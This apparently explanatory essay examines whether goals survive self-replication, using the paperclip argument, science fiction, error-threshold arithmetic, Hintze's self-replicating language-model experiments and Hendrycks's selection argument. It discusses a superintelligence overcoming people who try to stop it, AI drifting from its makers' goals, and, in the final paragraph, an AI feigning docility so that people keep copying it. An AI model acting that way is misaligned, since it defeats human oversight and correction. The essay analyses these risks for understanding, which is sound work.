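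An owner who visits in the eighteenth year will find about 262,000 factories and no metal, so he still can't tell whether the factories are copying themselves in order to make metal later or as an end in itself. To see progress, he could require every factory to spend half its effort on metal from the start. If that slows the doubling time to two years, the factories together make about 74 times as much metal as one factory would. This is a good result, but it is less than 1 per cent of what he could have had, so a machine with orders to maximise output would not choose it.

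The calculation generously assumes that material, energy and space are unlimited. If the site has room for only 1,000 factories, the lineage fills it in ten years. Waiting longer to smelt then gains nothing, so it smelts for the other ten and makes about 500 times what one factory would. The calculation also assumes that copies are perfect and never break down, and that the millionth tonne is worth as much as the first.

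Most importantly, the argument assumes that owners lose nothing by waiting, when they usually want some of their metal now. But a moderate preference for early delivery doesn't change the result. If the number of factories doubles every year, waiting another year is worthwhile unless a tonne next year is worth less than half a tonne today, and few investors are that impatient. If doubling took 20 years, though, a discount of only about 3.5 per cent a year would be enough to make the factory start smelting at once. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on fast copying, and is weaker for heavy industry than for anything that copies as quickly as software.

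### The paperclip argument

The best-known argument about a machine with a production goal comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. So if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake in designing its goals, it might turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

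Bostrom wrote of *facilities* for making paperclips, whereas many retellings have the universe turning into paperclips themselves. His wording fits the calculation that favors copying first, because for most of such a project's history its factories would not yet have made a paperclip.

In the 2003 version of the paperclip thought experiment, paperclips are only an example of where a mistake in the goal system might lead, and the programmers never asked for them. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine does what it was told. It manages a factory, and its final goal is to maximise paperclip production. The browser game *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player acts as the machine, is based on this later version. The difference matters because better wording could help with a badly chosen order but not with a goal that nobody chose.

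If every additional paperclip counts and nothing else does, simple arithmetic implies that more factories are better and that the machine never has enough. This doesn't show that anybody would build a machine with such a goal, or that the machine could overcome everyone who tried to stop it. Bostrom's case that it could overcome them depends on how capable he takes a superintelligence to be.

A machine clever enough to take over the Earth would probably realise that nobody wanted this, as many people object, but it might do so anyway. What people want affects a machine's actions only if its goal gives their wishes some weight. The humanoids, for example, know that Underhill wants to drive his own car, but they don't let him. A better form of the objection is that makers could build a machine that treats an order as evidence of what they want, as a sensible employee does, and asks when it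 is unsure. The paperclip argument doesn't show this to be impossible. But the makers would then have to specify whose wishes count and what to do when those people disagree, which is harder than specifying a number of paperclips.

### Does it help to ask for less?

A simpler remedy is to cap the goal. The apprentice wanted one bath of water and the bottle manufacturer wanted only as many bottles as he could sell. If the order is for a million paperclips instead of as many as possible, the machine should make a million and stop.

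A cap on the amount of metal would greatly reduce copying in the factory example, where the machines built 386,000 factories without one. Suppose the makers want only as much metal as one factory produces in 20 years. If they are happy to wait 20 years, one factory is enough. If they want the metal as soon as possible, the best plan is to copy for about 3.8 years, until there are roughly 14 factories, and then smelt for 17 months, finishing in a little over five years. (This calculation ignores fractions of a factory.)

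Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that capping a machine's goal would not be enough. Suppose a machine has made the million paperclips it was told to make. It can't be certain of this, because it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. If its only goal is to maximize the probability that it has met the target, with no penalty for using resources, it will keep recounting, inspecting the clips and building better instruments. If the order is for *at least* a million, it will also make spares. Each measure adds less certainty than the one before, but even a tiny gain is enough for the machine to continue, so in principle it could take over the Earth to make sure of a million paperclips.

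This reply is correct for the machine it describes, but most machines with a target work differently. An ordinary factory with a counter switches off when the counter reaches a million. It doesn't calculate the chance that the counter is wrong, so it doesn't keep working to reduce that chance. If the counter sticks at 999,999, the factory will keep going like the broom, but this is a familiar fault, and people can guard against it with a second counter.

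The reply also assumes that using resources carries no penalty. Suppose that after its first count the machine puts the chance of a shortfall at 1 per cent, that every check halves the remaining doubt, and that its goal subtracts one millionth of the value of success for each check. The thirteenth check reduces the doubt by slightly more than one in a million, so it is just worth making, but the fourteenth isn't, and the machine stops. Even a penalty this small turns an endless project into a short one. The makers can do this without listing everything they care about, but they need a measure of resource use that the machine can't get around.

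Another suggestion is to build a machine that settles for good enough, for example by accepting any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success. Bostrom objects that the machine could still choose an enormous plan, since that would pass the test too. He is right, but the machine would have no reason to prefer the enormous plan either. Whether it is dangerous would depend on how it searches for plans and which kind it tends to find first.

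Caps are harder to apply to a lineage than to a single machine. If the goal on the tape is "I have made a million paperclips", each copy must make its own million, so the total grows with the number of copies. The penalty for using resources has the same weakness, because a machine penalized only for its own checks could avoid the penalty by building copies to do the checking.

An impersonal cap, such as "there are a million paperclips", avoids this problem but requires every machine to know how many the others have made. In one factory, a careful count soon leaves only far-fetched doubts about the total. But a machine in a scattered population has good reason to doubt that distant copies have done their share, and may sensibly make extra in case they haven't. Bostrom's worry is therefore more realistic for self-replicating machines than for the single machine he had in mind.

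The makers could instead divide the quota. When a machine with a million paperclips to make builds a copy, it would keep half a million for itself and write the other half million on the copy's tape. The total stays at a million however many machines there are, and no machine needs information about the others. If a machine is lost, the lineage will fall short by that machine's share, which most makers would accept. But the cap depends on every machine halving its quota each time it copies itself. A machine with a fault in that step passes on the full amount, and if the fault is on the tape, so do all its descendants.

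## How do stories show copying changing the machines?

A fault on the tape is only one way writers have let a lineage change. In five works published between 1953 and 2017, machines start out with a job and their descendants turn into something the makers did not want. The cause is different in each: the machines redesign themselves, an engineer breeds them, they compete with nobody in charge, radiation damages their instructions, or a small share of them keeps drifting away. On a close reading, though, the goal hardly changes in two of these stories.

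### Weapons that design their successors

In Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war when the American side starts using "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades that find people by their body heat. Automatic factories deep underground behind the Soviet lines make them. At first, technicians on the Moon, where the American governments have fled, work on the designs. But nobody wants to go near the factories, so they run unattended, and after less than a year they are making types that no human designed.

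The Soviet soldiers are the first to discover the new types, which look like people. Variety One is a wounded soldier on a crutch who begs others to take him in. Variety Three is a thin little boy called David who carries a teddy bear. Once one gets inside a bunker, it lets in hundreds more. Major Hendricks, an American who crosses the lines to negotiate, meets three survivors called Rudi, Klaus and Tasso. The survivors know from the plates on two wrecked machines that a Second Variety must exist, but they don't know what it looks like.

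American troops wear a wrist tab whose radiation disables the claws. The new types have a lead lining that protects them from the tabs, and they kill soldiers of both armies. One of the survivors says that the machines are "Carrying out the original idea", and their goal does seem to be unchanged. The claws' job was to find and kill living people, and sparing Americans was never part of it. The tab just disabled any claw that came near it, so a factory trying to build claws that are better at reaching people would treat it as one more obstacle, like the lid of a bunker. If the makers had put the exemption for Americans into the goal itself, a factory redesigning the claws to serve that goal would have had a reason to keep it.

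A real change may come later, when one machine destroys others. Tasso rescues Hendricks with a bomb that destroys the claws around his bunker, then shoots Klaus, who bursts into gears and wheels. She leaves for the Moon Base in Hendricks's one-seat rocket, using the signal code he has given her. After she leaves, he reads the plate on Klaus's wreck and learns that Klaus was Variety Four. A row of identical Tassos walks towards him, each carrying the same kind of bomb. He takes some comfort from the thought that the machines have begun to build weapons to use against each other.

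The story's evidence for this is mixed. Tasso told Hendricks that each variety comes from a different factory and that they don't seem to work together, but she is unreliable. Davids and Wounded Soldiers share a bunker and fight side by side, and in the last scene they advance on Hendricks together with the Tassos. If all the varieties have the impersonal goal that no human being is left alive, it would be reasonable to lose a few hundred machines to get one of them to the Moon. On the other hand, every Tasso carries the bomb as standard equipment, which suggests that the bomb was designed for use against other machines.

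If the varieties are rivals, Dick doesn't explain why. The factories in his "Autofac" fight because they are short of tungsten, but he mentions no shortage here. Rivalry would make sense if each factory judged its designs by how many people they killed, since a person killed by a David would then be one fewer for the Tassos to kill.

The idea of machines designing their successors is coherent, and researchers have taken it seriously. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes a 1991 paper by J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, who considered whether artificial organisms could speed up their own evolution by deliberately rewriting their genetic material. To redesign themselves this way, machines need some way to tell which designs work. Dick's factories could have one, because the claws bring back the remains of the people they kill.

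The speed of the change is harder to believe. Within a year the factories go from making a crawling sphere to making a robot that passes for a young woman, who smokes, drinks coffee and argues convincingly about who might be a robot. Dick wanted such good imitations because the question of who is human and who only appears to be was his "grand theme", as he called it in a comment reproduced on the website Philip K. Dick Fans.

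### Breeding a weapon by starvation

In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an engineer called Cookling supervises machines that are left to improve by selection. He and the narrator, Bud, land on a small island on the equator with ten crates, seven of which contain only lumps of iron, copper and zinc. They spend three days distributing the metal in heaps, some mixed and some of a single metal, and Bud has to bury some of the lumps. The last crate holds a metal crab that weighs about ten pounds and runs on sunlight. Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory, but Bud thinks he is lying.

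Cookling's account is true but incomplete. The crab builds copies of itself from the metal, and the copies do the same. The copies vary slightly because the crabs build imprecisely. When the loose metal runs out, a crab can get more only by taking another crab apart, and Cookling expects this struggle to produce a better machine than he could design. He plans to release the winner in enemy territory, where it would turn tanks and guns into more crabs. But the fighting produces larger and larger crabs, and a giant one kills Cookling for the metal in his false teeth.

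Throughout the story, the crabs' goal is to collect metal and build more crabs, but starvation changes where they look for the metal. Cookling wants a machine that will destroy an enemy's weapons, but in his experiment crabs benefit from taking metal from whatever is nearest and gain nothing by leaving him alone. They also have no equivalent of the wrist tab to protect him.

He may also have bred the wrong weapon for his purpose. Once the crabs have used up the loose metal, there is no more to add, so a crab that weighs ten times as much takes the place of ten small ones. Size helps in fights on the crowded island, so small crabs that copy themselves quickly lose there, even though they would probably be the most destructive kind in a country full of undefended steel.

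Selection works on Dneprov's crabs only if they inherit their parents' differences. Under von Neumann's scheme, a crab accidentally built too large would have offspring of normal size, because its tape would be unchanged. Dneprov's crabs must therefore copy their own bodies or make mistakes in copying a stored description. Copying the body is possible in principle. *More Recent Developments* notes that in the 1970s Richard Laing showed that a simple automaton could reproduce by inspecting itself and pass on changes acquired during its life.

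Other parts of the plot are more convenient. The original crab has a dark-red crystal in the mirror on its back, and it is unclear how its descendants could make another from iron, copper and zinc. The experiment also has to fit into the three weeks before the ship returns. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020 that physical self-copying systems reproduced so slowly, and needed such special surroundings, that significant evolution among them would require much more research.

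### Simple machines that outlast clever ones

In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), machines compete without anyone arranging it. The crew of the spaceship *Invincible* land on a bleak planet, Regis III, to find out what happened to their sister ship, the *Condor*, whose crew have completely lost their memories. They discover that swarms of tiny, insect-like metal machines caused the memory loss. A single machine is harmless and can do very little. When something threatens the machines, they gather into an enormous cloud and disable the threat with a surge of electromagnetic interference.

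The crew guesses that the swarms descend from self-replicating machines left behind by an alien ship that landed a very long time ago. The machines presumably served that ship's crew, but nobody knows what their tasks were. The machines competed and fought until two kinds remained, the swarms and motionless metal growths that look like bushes. Other machines that must have been much cleverer have vanished.

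If the theory is right, the original goal disappeared because it no longer helped any machine to survive. Once the aliens had gone, a machine that kept working for them would have used energy that its rivals put into copying and fighting. The swarms have no new goal, in the sense of an outcome they plan for, and only respond to a disturbance and then disperse.

This makes the swarms in *The Invincible* very hard to deal with. Williamson's humanoids would discuss their directive with anyone, and the men in "Autofac" could set a trap for the factories because they knew what the factories needed. The crew of the *Invincible* have nothing to offer the swarms and can't frighten them. They attack with increasingly powerful weapons before accepting that destroying the swarms would mean disrupting the entire planet.

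Rohan, the ship's navigator, walks into the canyons to look for four missing men. He stays calm and wears a device that hides his brain activity, and the swarms leave him alone. He finds some of the men dead and returns convinced that people should leave the planet as it is. The humans can end the conflict on their own because the swarm isn't trying to win it.

Lem's mechanism needs the fewest special assumptions of the five. Machines that copy themselves with variations and run short of something they need will undergo selection, whether or not anybody intended it. Some evidence suggests that selection can favour the less capable. In Tierra, a computer world of self-copying programs, the copying was slightly unreliable and the programs competed for memory and processor time. *More Recent Developments* recounts that small parasites evolved that could not copy themselves without using their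 neighbours' copying code. Intelligence could disappear in a similar way if building a brain for each copy used more material and energy than the brain helped the machine obtain.

Tierra is only a partial parallel, because its parasites depended on the more complex programs around them and so could not have replaced them entirely. Lem's swarms, by contrast, have outlived their clever rivals.

The swarm's weapon is also a little too convenient. Machines at war with robots could plausibly evolve a way to scramble electronic brains, but it is less clear why the same field should wipe a human memory. Unused abilities also tend to decay, and the last clever robot died long before the *Condor* arrived. Lem partly answers this by having animals live in the planet's sea but not on its land. The swarms may have kept the ability by using it to drive animals back into the sea.

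### Damage that leaves a working factory

In 1974, the computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested that self-replicating machines might carry messages between the stars, and then asked, "What if they start to mutate?" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). James P. Hogan's novel *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983), inspired by the NASA study of a lunar factory, gives one possible answer.

About a million years ago, an alien civilisation sends robotic factory ships to many worlds. Their function, according to the novel's publisher, Arc Manor, is "seeding suitable planets for exploitation". Radiation from an exploding star damages one ship, which drifts for a hundred thousand years before landing on Saturn's moon Titan. Its database is faulty, so it produces imperfect copies, and these evolve into an ecology of machines. Eventually the ecology includes the Taloids, intelligent robots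 who have kingdoms and priests, live in houses that grow, and revere a mythical creator called the Lifemaker.

None of the Taloids works for the aliens or knows that the aliens existed. When an expedition arrives from Earth, some of its leaders want to use the Taloids as forced labour to exploit Titan, which is close to what the aliens built the original machines to do. By then, however, the Taloids have aims of their own, and the novel ends with the two sides agreeing to share Titan's resources as equals.

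The accident is the weak point of Hogan's story, because the damage has to be serious but happen to spare everything the machines need to reproduce. Von Neumann saw that damage to the copying instructions usually leaves offspring sterile, and radiation bad enough to make the ship abandon its mission would probably have ruined those instructions too.

The aliens sent many ships, which makes this more plausible. If hundreds of them suffered similar accidents, nearly all would fail and leave nothing behind, but one survivor would be enough to populate a moon. After that first success, luck matters less, because machines that can't copy themselves leave no descendants. The radiation also need not have damaged the order to serve the aliens. A factory that lost this order through a later copying error would have more material left for building factories, so its descendants would tend to outnumber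 the factories that still obeyed.

Freitas had already tried to protect the description in his 1979–80 design for a self-replicating interstellar probe, which gave the central computer six redundant stores for it. A machine with six stores can compare them and ignore one that differs from the rest. This works well against independent faults, but an exploding star, the accident in Hogan's story, could damage all six at once because they are in the same ship.

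Evolution on Titan also has to move quickly. Freitas estimated that his probe's seed factory would take 53.7 years to double. At that rate, the 900,000 years after the landing would allow roughly 17,000 doublings, if supplies and space permitted. That is not many generations for a damaged factory to evolve into a society with heretics, although smaller machines could reproduce much faster and the process started with a sophisticated computer.

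A more serious difficulty is that, according to *More Recent Developments*, no artificial system up to 2020 had kept producing novelty as life on Earth does. After an initial burst of activity, these systems settled into a more or less stable state. Life shows that evolution can go on for much longer, so Hogan's ecology isn't impossible, but it assumes a kind of evolution that researchers had not achieved.

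### A steady leak

In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), drift happens all the time at a rate set by the rules. In the last stage, when the machine has used up the Earth, it launches von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves as they spread. Their shared goal is to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips.

The player designs the probes by dividing a limited number of points, called trust, among their abilities. The Universal Paperclips Wiki, which players maintain, lists these as speed, exploration, self-replication, protection from hazards, and building factories and two types of drone. A small fraction of the probes constantly drifts out of the player's control. This fraction grows with the probes' trust, so making them more capable also makes them less reliable. Once there are a million drifters, they begin to attack.

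In a growing population, a constant rate of loss makes this war inevitable, and the rate affects only when it starts. Suppose that one probe in a thousand drifts in the time the population takes to double. There will be a million drifters when there are about a billion loyal probes. If only one in a million drifts, there will be a million drifters when there are about a trillion loyal probes. That thousandfold improvement in reliability delays the war by only ten doublings.

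Once the war starts, the player can give the probes a new ability, combat, but it draws on the same supply of points as their other abilities. In notes titled *Universal Paperclips*, after the game, one player describes putting 7 of 20 points into self-replication before the war. During the war, the player reduced replication to 4 and put 5 into combat, taking most of the other points for combat from factories and drones.

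How much a point of combat is worth depends on the numbers on each side. The wiki's page on *Combat* works out the odds from the game's formulas:

| Points in combat | One probe destroys one drifter | Two probes destroy one drifter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | never |
| 3 | never | 56% |
| 4 | never | 83% |
| 5 | 33% | always |
| 8 | 83% | always |
| 10 | always | always |

Outnumbering the drifters can therefore make up for weaker weapons. A player who neglects replication will have too few probes to do this, but according to the wiki, probes with high replication and low combat can die faster than they multiply. More trust would let the player raise both, but it would also create more drifters.

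The rule is a reasonable simplification. Lantz doesn't explain what happens inside a probe when it drifts, but a designer who knew only how often machines fail could still learn something from the game. The drifters' behaviour is less plausible. According to the wiki, the number of living drifters plus the number killed always equals the number of probes lost to drift. So no drifter ever builds another, even though each was a self-replicating probe until it drifted. If drifters kept that ability, their numbers would grow even after the player had stopped every new case of drift, and the game would be much harder to win.

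The drifters also fight as one army. Probes that go wrong separately should end up with many different goals, so they would have as much reason to fight each other as to fight the player. The game's ending partly reflects this. The drifters' leader, the Emperor of Drift, describes them as "quarrelsome and weak" and tells the player that the drifters have too many purposes, while the player, with no matter left to convert, is about to have none.

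The Emperor offers the player exile in a new universe, which would leave what remains of the old one to the drifters. Accepting restarts the game, while a player who refuses eliminates drift for good and then dismantles the probes, the drones, the factories and finally the machine's own memory to make the last few paperclips.

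## Can a goal survive many generations of copying?

The rules of *Universal Paperclips* set the share of probes that drift. For a machine that copies a tape, the rate of drift follows from the length of the tape, the accuracy of the copier and the number of generations.

Suppose that a tape holds L bits and that each bit has an independent chance ε of changing whenever a machine copies it. A bit survives one copying with probability 1 − ε. For the whole tape to survive g generations, all L bits must survive g copyings, which happens with probability

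(1 − ε)^(Lg) ≈ e^(−εLg)

where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. Take a tape of a billion bits, a copier that gets one bit in a billion wrong, and 50 generations. Each copying adds one error on average, and the chance that the last tape in the chain matches the first is about e^(−50), or 2 in 10²².

Fifty doublings produce about 10¹⁵ machines. If parents keep working and keep their own tapes, some of these machines are far fewer than 50 copyings away from the original. On average, about 6 million machines, or one in 180 million, would still have a perfect tape.

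Most of these errors may not affect the goal. If the goal takes up a thousandth of the tape, it has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving 50 rounds of copying unchanged. But a machine also needs the parts that read the goal and act on it, and the description of those parts may be much longer than the goal itself.

Error correction greatly improves the odds. If each machine carries three copies of the tape and uses the majority value for each bit before building, a bit goes wrong only if two copies fail in the same place. The probability of that is about 3ε², or 3 in 10¹⁸. Over 50 generations, the chance of any error in a billion bits falls to about 1.5 in 10 million.

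That figure is for one line of descent. In the whole population, about 3 million of the 10¹⁵ copies would still contain a new error. With five tapes, an error gets through only if three fail in the same place, so the chance of any error in the whole population is about 1 per cent.

These figures assume that faults are independent and that the circuit comparing the tapes never fails. The second assumption is less of a problem than it seems. The essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?* refers to theorems about computers built from unreliable parts. If each part's error rate is below a certain threshold, a moderate amount of extra work brings the error rate of the whole computation exponentially close to zero. But comparing the tapes would not reveal a design flaw shared by every machine, because all five tapes would contain it.

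### When selection protects a message

Most errors do nothing or break the machine. The dangerous ones help it to copy itself. Suppose that one machine in a million has a variant tape and leaves 10 per cent more copies than the others. The ratio of variants to the rest grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, so the variants become the majority after

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 145 generations

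A factory that spent about a tenth of its time on its job could gain an advantage of this size by dropping the job. Making the variant rarer at the start delays its spread less than one might expect. A variant that began as one machine in 10¹⁵ would need 362 generations.

No population on one planet could double 145 times, so the calculation applies to machines that have filled their site and build copies only to replace those that wear out. After 50 generations, only about one machine in 8,500 would be a variant. Variants therefore pose little risk if the lineage finishes its work and stops by then, but they are a danger if it runs indefinitely.

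Selection can also protect a tape, by removing machines with damaged ones. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit of this protection in the 1970s. Suppose that a machine with an intact tape leaves σ times as many copies as a machine with a damaged one, and that damaged tapes practically never mutate back. Only a fraction e^(−εL) of the intact machine's copies are themselves intact. Intact tapes therefore persist only if σe^(−εL) is greater than 1, which means that

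L < ln(σ) / ε

This limit is called the error threshold. If the message is longer or the copier less accurate, selection cannot preserve the message. With one error per copy, as in the example above, an intact tape must leave more than 2.7 times as many copies as a damaged one to survive. If it leaves only twice as many, it disappears, even though it is the best copier in the population. Even a tenfold advantage would keep only about 30 per cent of the machines intact. The biologist Axel Kowald has applied this kind of reasoning to interstellar probes.

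Living cells stay within the limit by correcting their errors. According to the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, the basic process of copying DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but in cells with a nucleus, proofreading and repair generally reduce the error rate to no more than one in ten billion.

Under Eigen's formula, selection can preserve a goal only if the goal helps machines copy themselves. If a machine with a damaged goal copies itself just as well as the others, σ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so selection cannot preserve a goal of any length. If working for the makers takes time away from copying, σ is below 1 and selection favours machines that have lost the goal. In either case, the makers have to rely on error correction or on choosing which machines may copy themselves.

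### Language models that write their own offspring

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows both effects in an experiment with self-copying programs. The replicators are small language models, programs that predict text one symbol at a time. Each model learns a single text, its genome, and writes it out when prompted with "Let there be life!" The genome is a program for building and training a new model. An outside program, called the box, runs the genome, and the new model trains on the same genome that built it. The box then prompts the new model for a genome.

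The genome thus has two uses, like von Neumann's tape. The model picks each symbol at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so unless it has memorised the genome perfectly, it makes errors, which are the mutations. The box prevents a model from copying its parent's files, so it inherits everything through the text.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest were sterile, much as von Neumann had predicted for damage to the copying machinery. One saved its new model under a garbled filename, where the box didn't look for it. When Hintze added comments, which a computer copies but never executes, harmless mutations appeared too. One mutation changed "ever" to "evs." and passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring. Five of nine leading AI models also wrote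 a working genome when asked.

To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze started with a deliberately poor one, whose offspring were exact copies only 5.5 per cent of the time. A hundred models each received the same amount of computation and used whatever remained after their own training to produce offspring. Within 16 generations, copy fidelity rose to 92 per cent because of two mutations, each of which deleted a line break and so disabled two settings at once. One made the model larger and the other made it learn faster. The accurate copiers spread because they left more working offspring, without anyone selecting them.

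In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources they used to replicate, which seemed a reasonable proxy for replicating successfully. A mutant that barely trained its offspring supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. The offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze then gave three lineages something extra to pass on to their offspring. At every step, a program tested some of the current model's offspring and continued with the best.

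One lineage carried a controller, a string of 64 letters that steered a simulated agent as it tried to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent had a blind spot, so it could play perfectly only by remembering what it had seen. The program chose parents only by their score on this task. By design, the genome also changed about four of the controller's letters per generation and left the rest of the text unchanged. The first controller did no better than chance, but by step 107 the lineage had a perfect one.

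The other two lineages carried material that did not affect which offspring the program selected. One had an abridged short story by Ambrose Bierce about a chess-playing automaton that kills its inventor. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and many of its words, shrinking from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so it took fewer resources to copy. The other had 100 facts written as questions and answers. After 300 steps, 26 of them had changed. For example, a question about the sport played at Wimbledon now began with "Sporo". The model could answer only 84 of the questions.

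Even in the lineage with the perfect controller, the parts that nobody scored deteriorated. A mutation at step 2 often doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and after another at step 97, the genome's mutation code could no longer write three of the controller's twelve possible letters. A goal that makers write on the tape but never check is in the same position as Bierce's story.

### Populations that stopped changing

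Hintze also tried a design in which the weights themselves were the genome. The model wrote out a program that copied its weights and changed a few at random. Hintze ran 100 populations from each of four ancestors with different mutation rates. Their controllers improved from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent on average and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage built up faster than selection could remove it. This kind of meltdown is related to Eigen's threshold, but it happens in small populations, where good copies can disappear by chance, whereas Eigen's limit applies to populations of any size.

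Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a small change had turned part of the mutation instruction into a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. Models with this change spread because copying introduced no new fatal errors into their offspring.

So selection can produce perfect copying even if no one intends it. But these populations preserved the controllers they had at the time, none of which performed close to perfectly. Hintze tried to prevent this freezing by assigning zero fitness to any child identical to its parent, but all 80 populations under that rule died out.

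A larger model could instead teach its offspring. Hintze trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model already trained on an enormous amount of text, to write out a genome as well. The genome built a blank model of the same design and trained it on text that the parent generated. After about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the child copied the genome almost perfectly, but its margin over chance on seven standard tests was only about a third of its parent's.

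The child was more likely to keep the facts its parent was most confident in, and it imitated the parent least well on text unlike the parent's own writing. If a goal had an exception that rarely came up in the parent's writing, teaching would probably lose the exception before the rule, though Hintze did not test this.

The results come from very small systems. The evolved models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, and most of what they learned was their own genome. The experiments with the story, the facts and the controller each followed a single lineage. The teaching experiment used one small pretrained model and measured only its children, although one child trained a grandchild. None of the replicators had a goal in the sense of an outcome it planned for. The experiments therefore show how copying and selection affect the contents of a genome, but not how a capable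 machine would treat its own aims.

### Preserving a goal for a trillion years

A computer can exactly copy the file that holds an AI system's weights, so a capable system would have little reason to reproduce by reciting its genome. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that this could make goals last for millions and perhaps trillions of years. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can, the paper argues that people could perfectly preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values and build institutions that competently pursued those values for that long.

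The argument is that digital storage can hold complicated values, error correction keeps the stored version accurate, and copies in many places protect it from local disasters. If the institutions also work as intended, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by someone capable enough could end the arrangement.

The arithmetic supports the claim about storage. Suppose five stores hold a billion bits each, one bit in a billion fails every year, and the stores compare their contents annually and repair any differences. Over a trillion years, the chance of a single uncorrected error is about 1 in 100,000. Somebody or something would have to keep replacing the hardware, but corruption of the message is not a serious obstacle.

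Storing a file may not be enough to preserve a goal. If a machine keeps its goal as an explicit rule for scoring outcomes, separate from everything else it knows, then protecting the rule protects the goal. But people's values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that experience can change. If the same is true of an AI system, its makers would have to preserve the entire system, and a running copy would begin to differ from the stored version as soon as it learned anything.

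### Changes that happen after copying

Machines in the same lineage can come to differ through learning, even when every copy is perfect. Two identical factories might be built at different sites. Inspectors weigh the metal every month at the first, but only read the factory's own reports at the second. If the factories learn from what earns approval, the first may become better at smelting and the second at writing reports. If the second factory then copies its current state, its copies will inherit its habits.

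The makers could avoid this by building every new machine from the original file and regularly resetting the old ones. But then the lineage would lose anything useful its members had learned, unless someone could separate the useful lessons from the harmful ones. A short working life between resets is a compromise, since it gives each machine less time to change.

An unchanged instruction can also change in meaning as the world changes. Suppose the tape tells mining machines to leave inhabited places alone, and centuries later they reach a town that contains only robots. Some machines might count it as inhabited while others start digging. Their tapes are identical, so comparing them won't settle the disagreement. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* similarly argues that error correction requires a definition of an error, and that in thinking as imprecise as ours, this definition is unclear.

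One remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the first machine and consult it about difficult cases. This would catch a gradual change that none of the working machines had noticed. But the first machine has never seen a town of robots either. Its answer would extend the goal to a new case, and the makers might have extended it differently.

A machine that deliberately designs a better successor, instead of copying itself, can't confirm that its goal has survived by checking for an exact match. It needs some other test, and the successor may be too complicated for it to understand fully. Even if the machine has a strong motive to pass on its goal, it may not know how.

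A lineage that redesigns itself could also change more in one generation than a lineage with copying errors would in thousands. The computer scientist Luc Steels and two biologists have warned about AI systems that evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect such systems to pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design, without waiting for lucky mutations.

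### Natural selection among AI systems

Selection needs variation, which can come from sources other than copying errors. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between governments will supply it. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others.

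AI systems seem to meet all three. Different organisations build different systems, new systems reuse the designs and data of old ones, and customers adopt some systems more widely than others. Hendrycks stresses that a system can carry forward an earlier one's traits merely by imitating it.

The Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes between generations, makes this clearer. Let z be the share of its time that a machine spends on its makers' work, w the number of copies it leaves, and Δz the difference between the machine and its copies. With bars for averages, the change in the average is

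Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term is the effect of some machines leaving more copies than others, and the second is the effect of copies differing from their parents. Perfect copying makes the second term zero but does not change the first. Suppose half the machines spend 10 per cent of their time on the makers' work, while the other half spend none and leave 10 per cent more copies. The average share of time spent on that work falls from 5 per cent to about 4.8 per cent in one generation, even if every copy is exact.

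Hendrycks expects the traits that spread to be selfish, in the sense that they help a system propagate at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He compares an AI agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will tend to earn more for its owner, and other companies will copy it. As competition pushes people to hand over more decisions, AI systems may eventually design the next generation themselves. Hendrycks thinks the systems least bound by their original programming would then improve fastest and drift furthest. On this view, it isn't enough for some developers to build safe systems, because less careful developers will outcompete them.

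Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by seldom letting aggressive dogs breed. When people control reproduction, the population is domesticated and its traits depend on what the breeders want. Selection regularly produces selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks uses a definition that covers both kinds of selection but draws a conclusion that holds only for the blind kind.

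They do not claim that domesticated systems are safe, since people breed fighting dogs, and armies may want dangerous AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves and competing without supervision would be a grave danger, and they compare such systems to escaped livestock that have "gone feral".

An intelligent system might pretend to be docile so that people keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with that motive is already selfish, so the pretence cannot explain how selfishness evolved. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks's argument about selection, but the concern remains if a system could acquire the motive in another way, such as through training.

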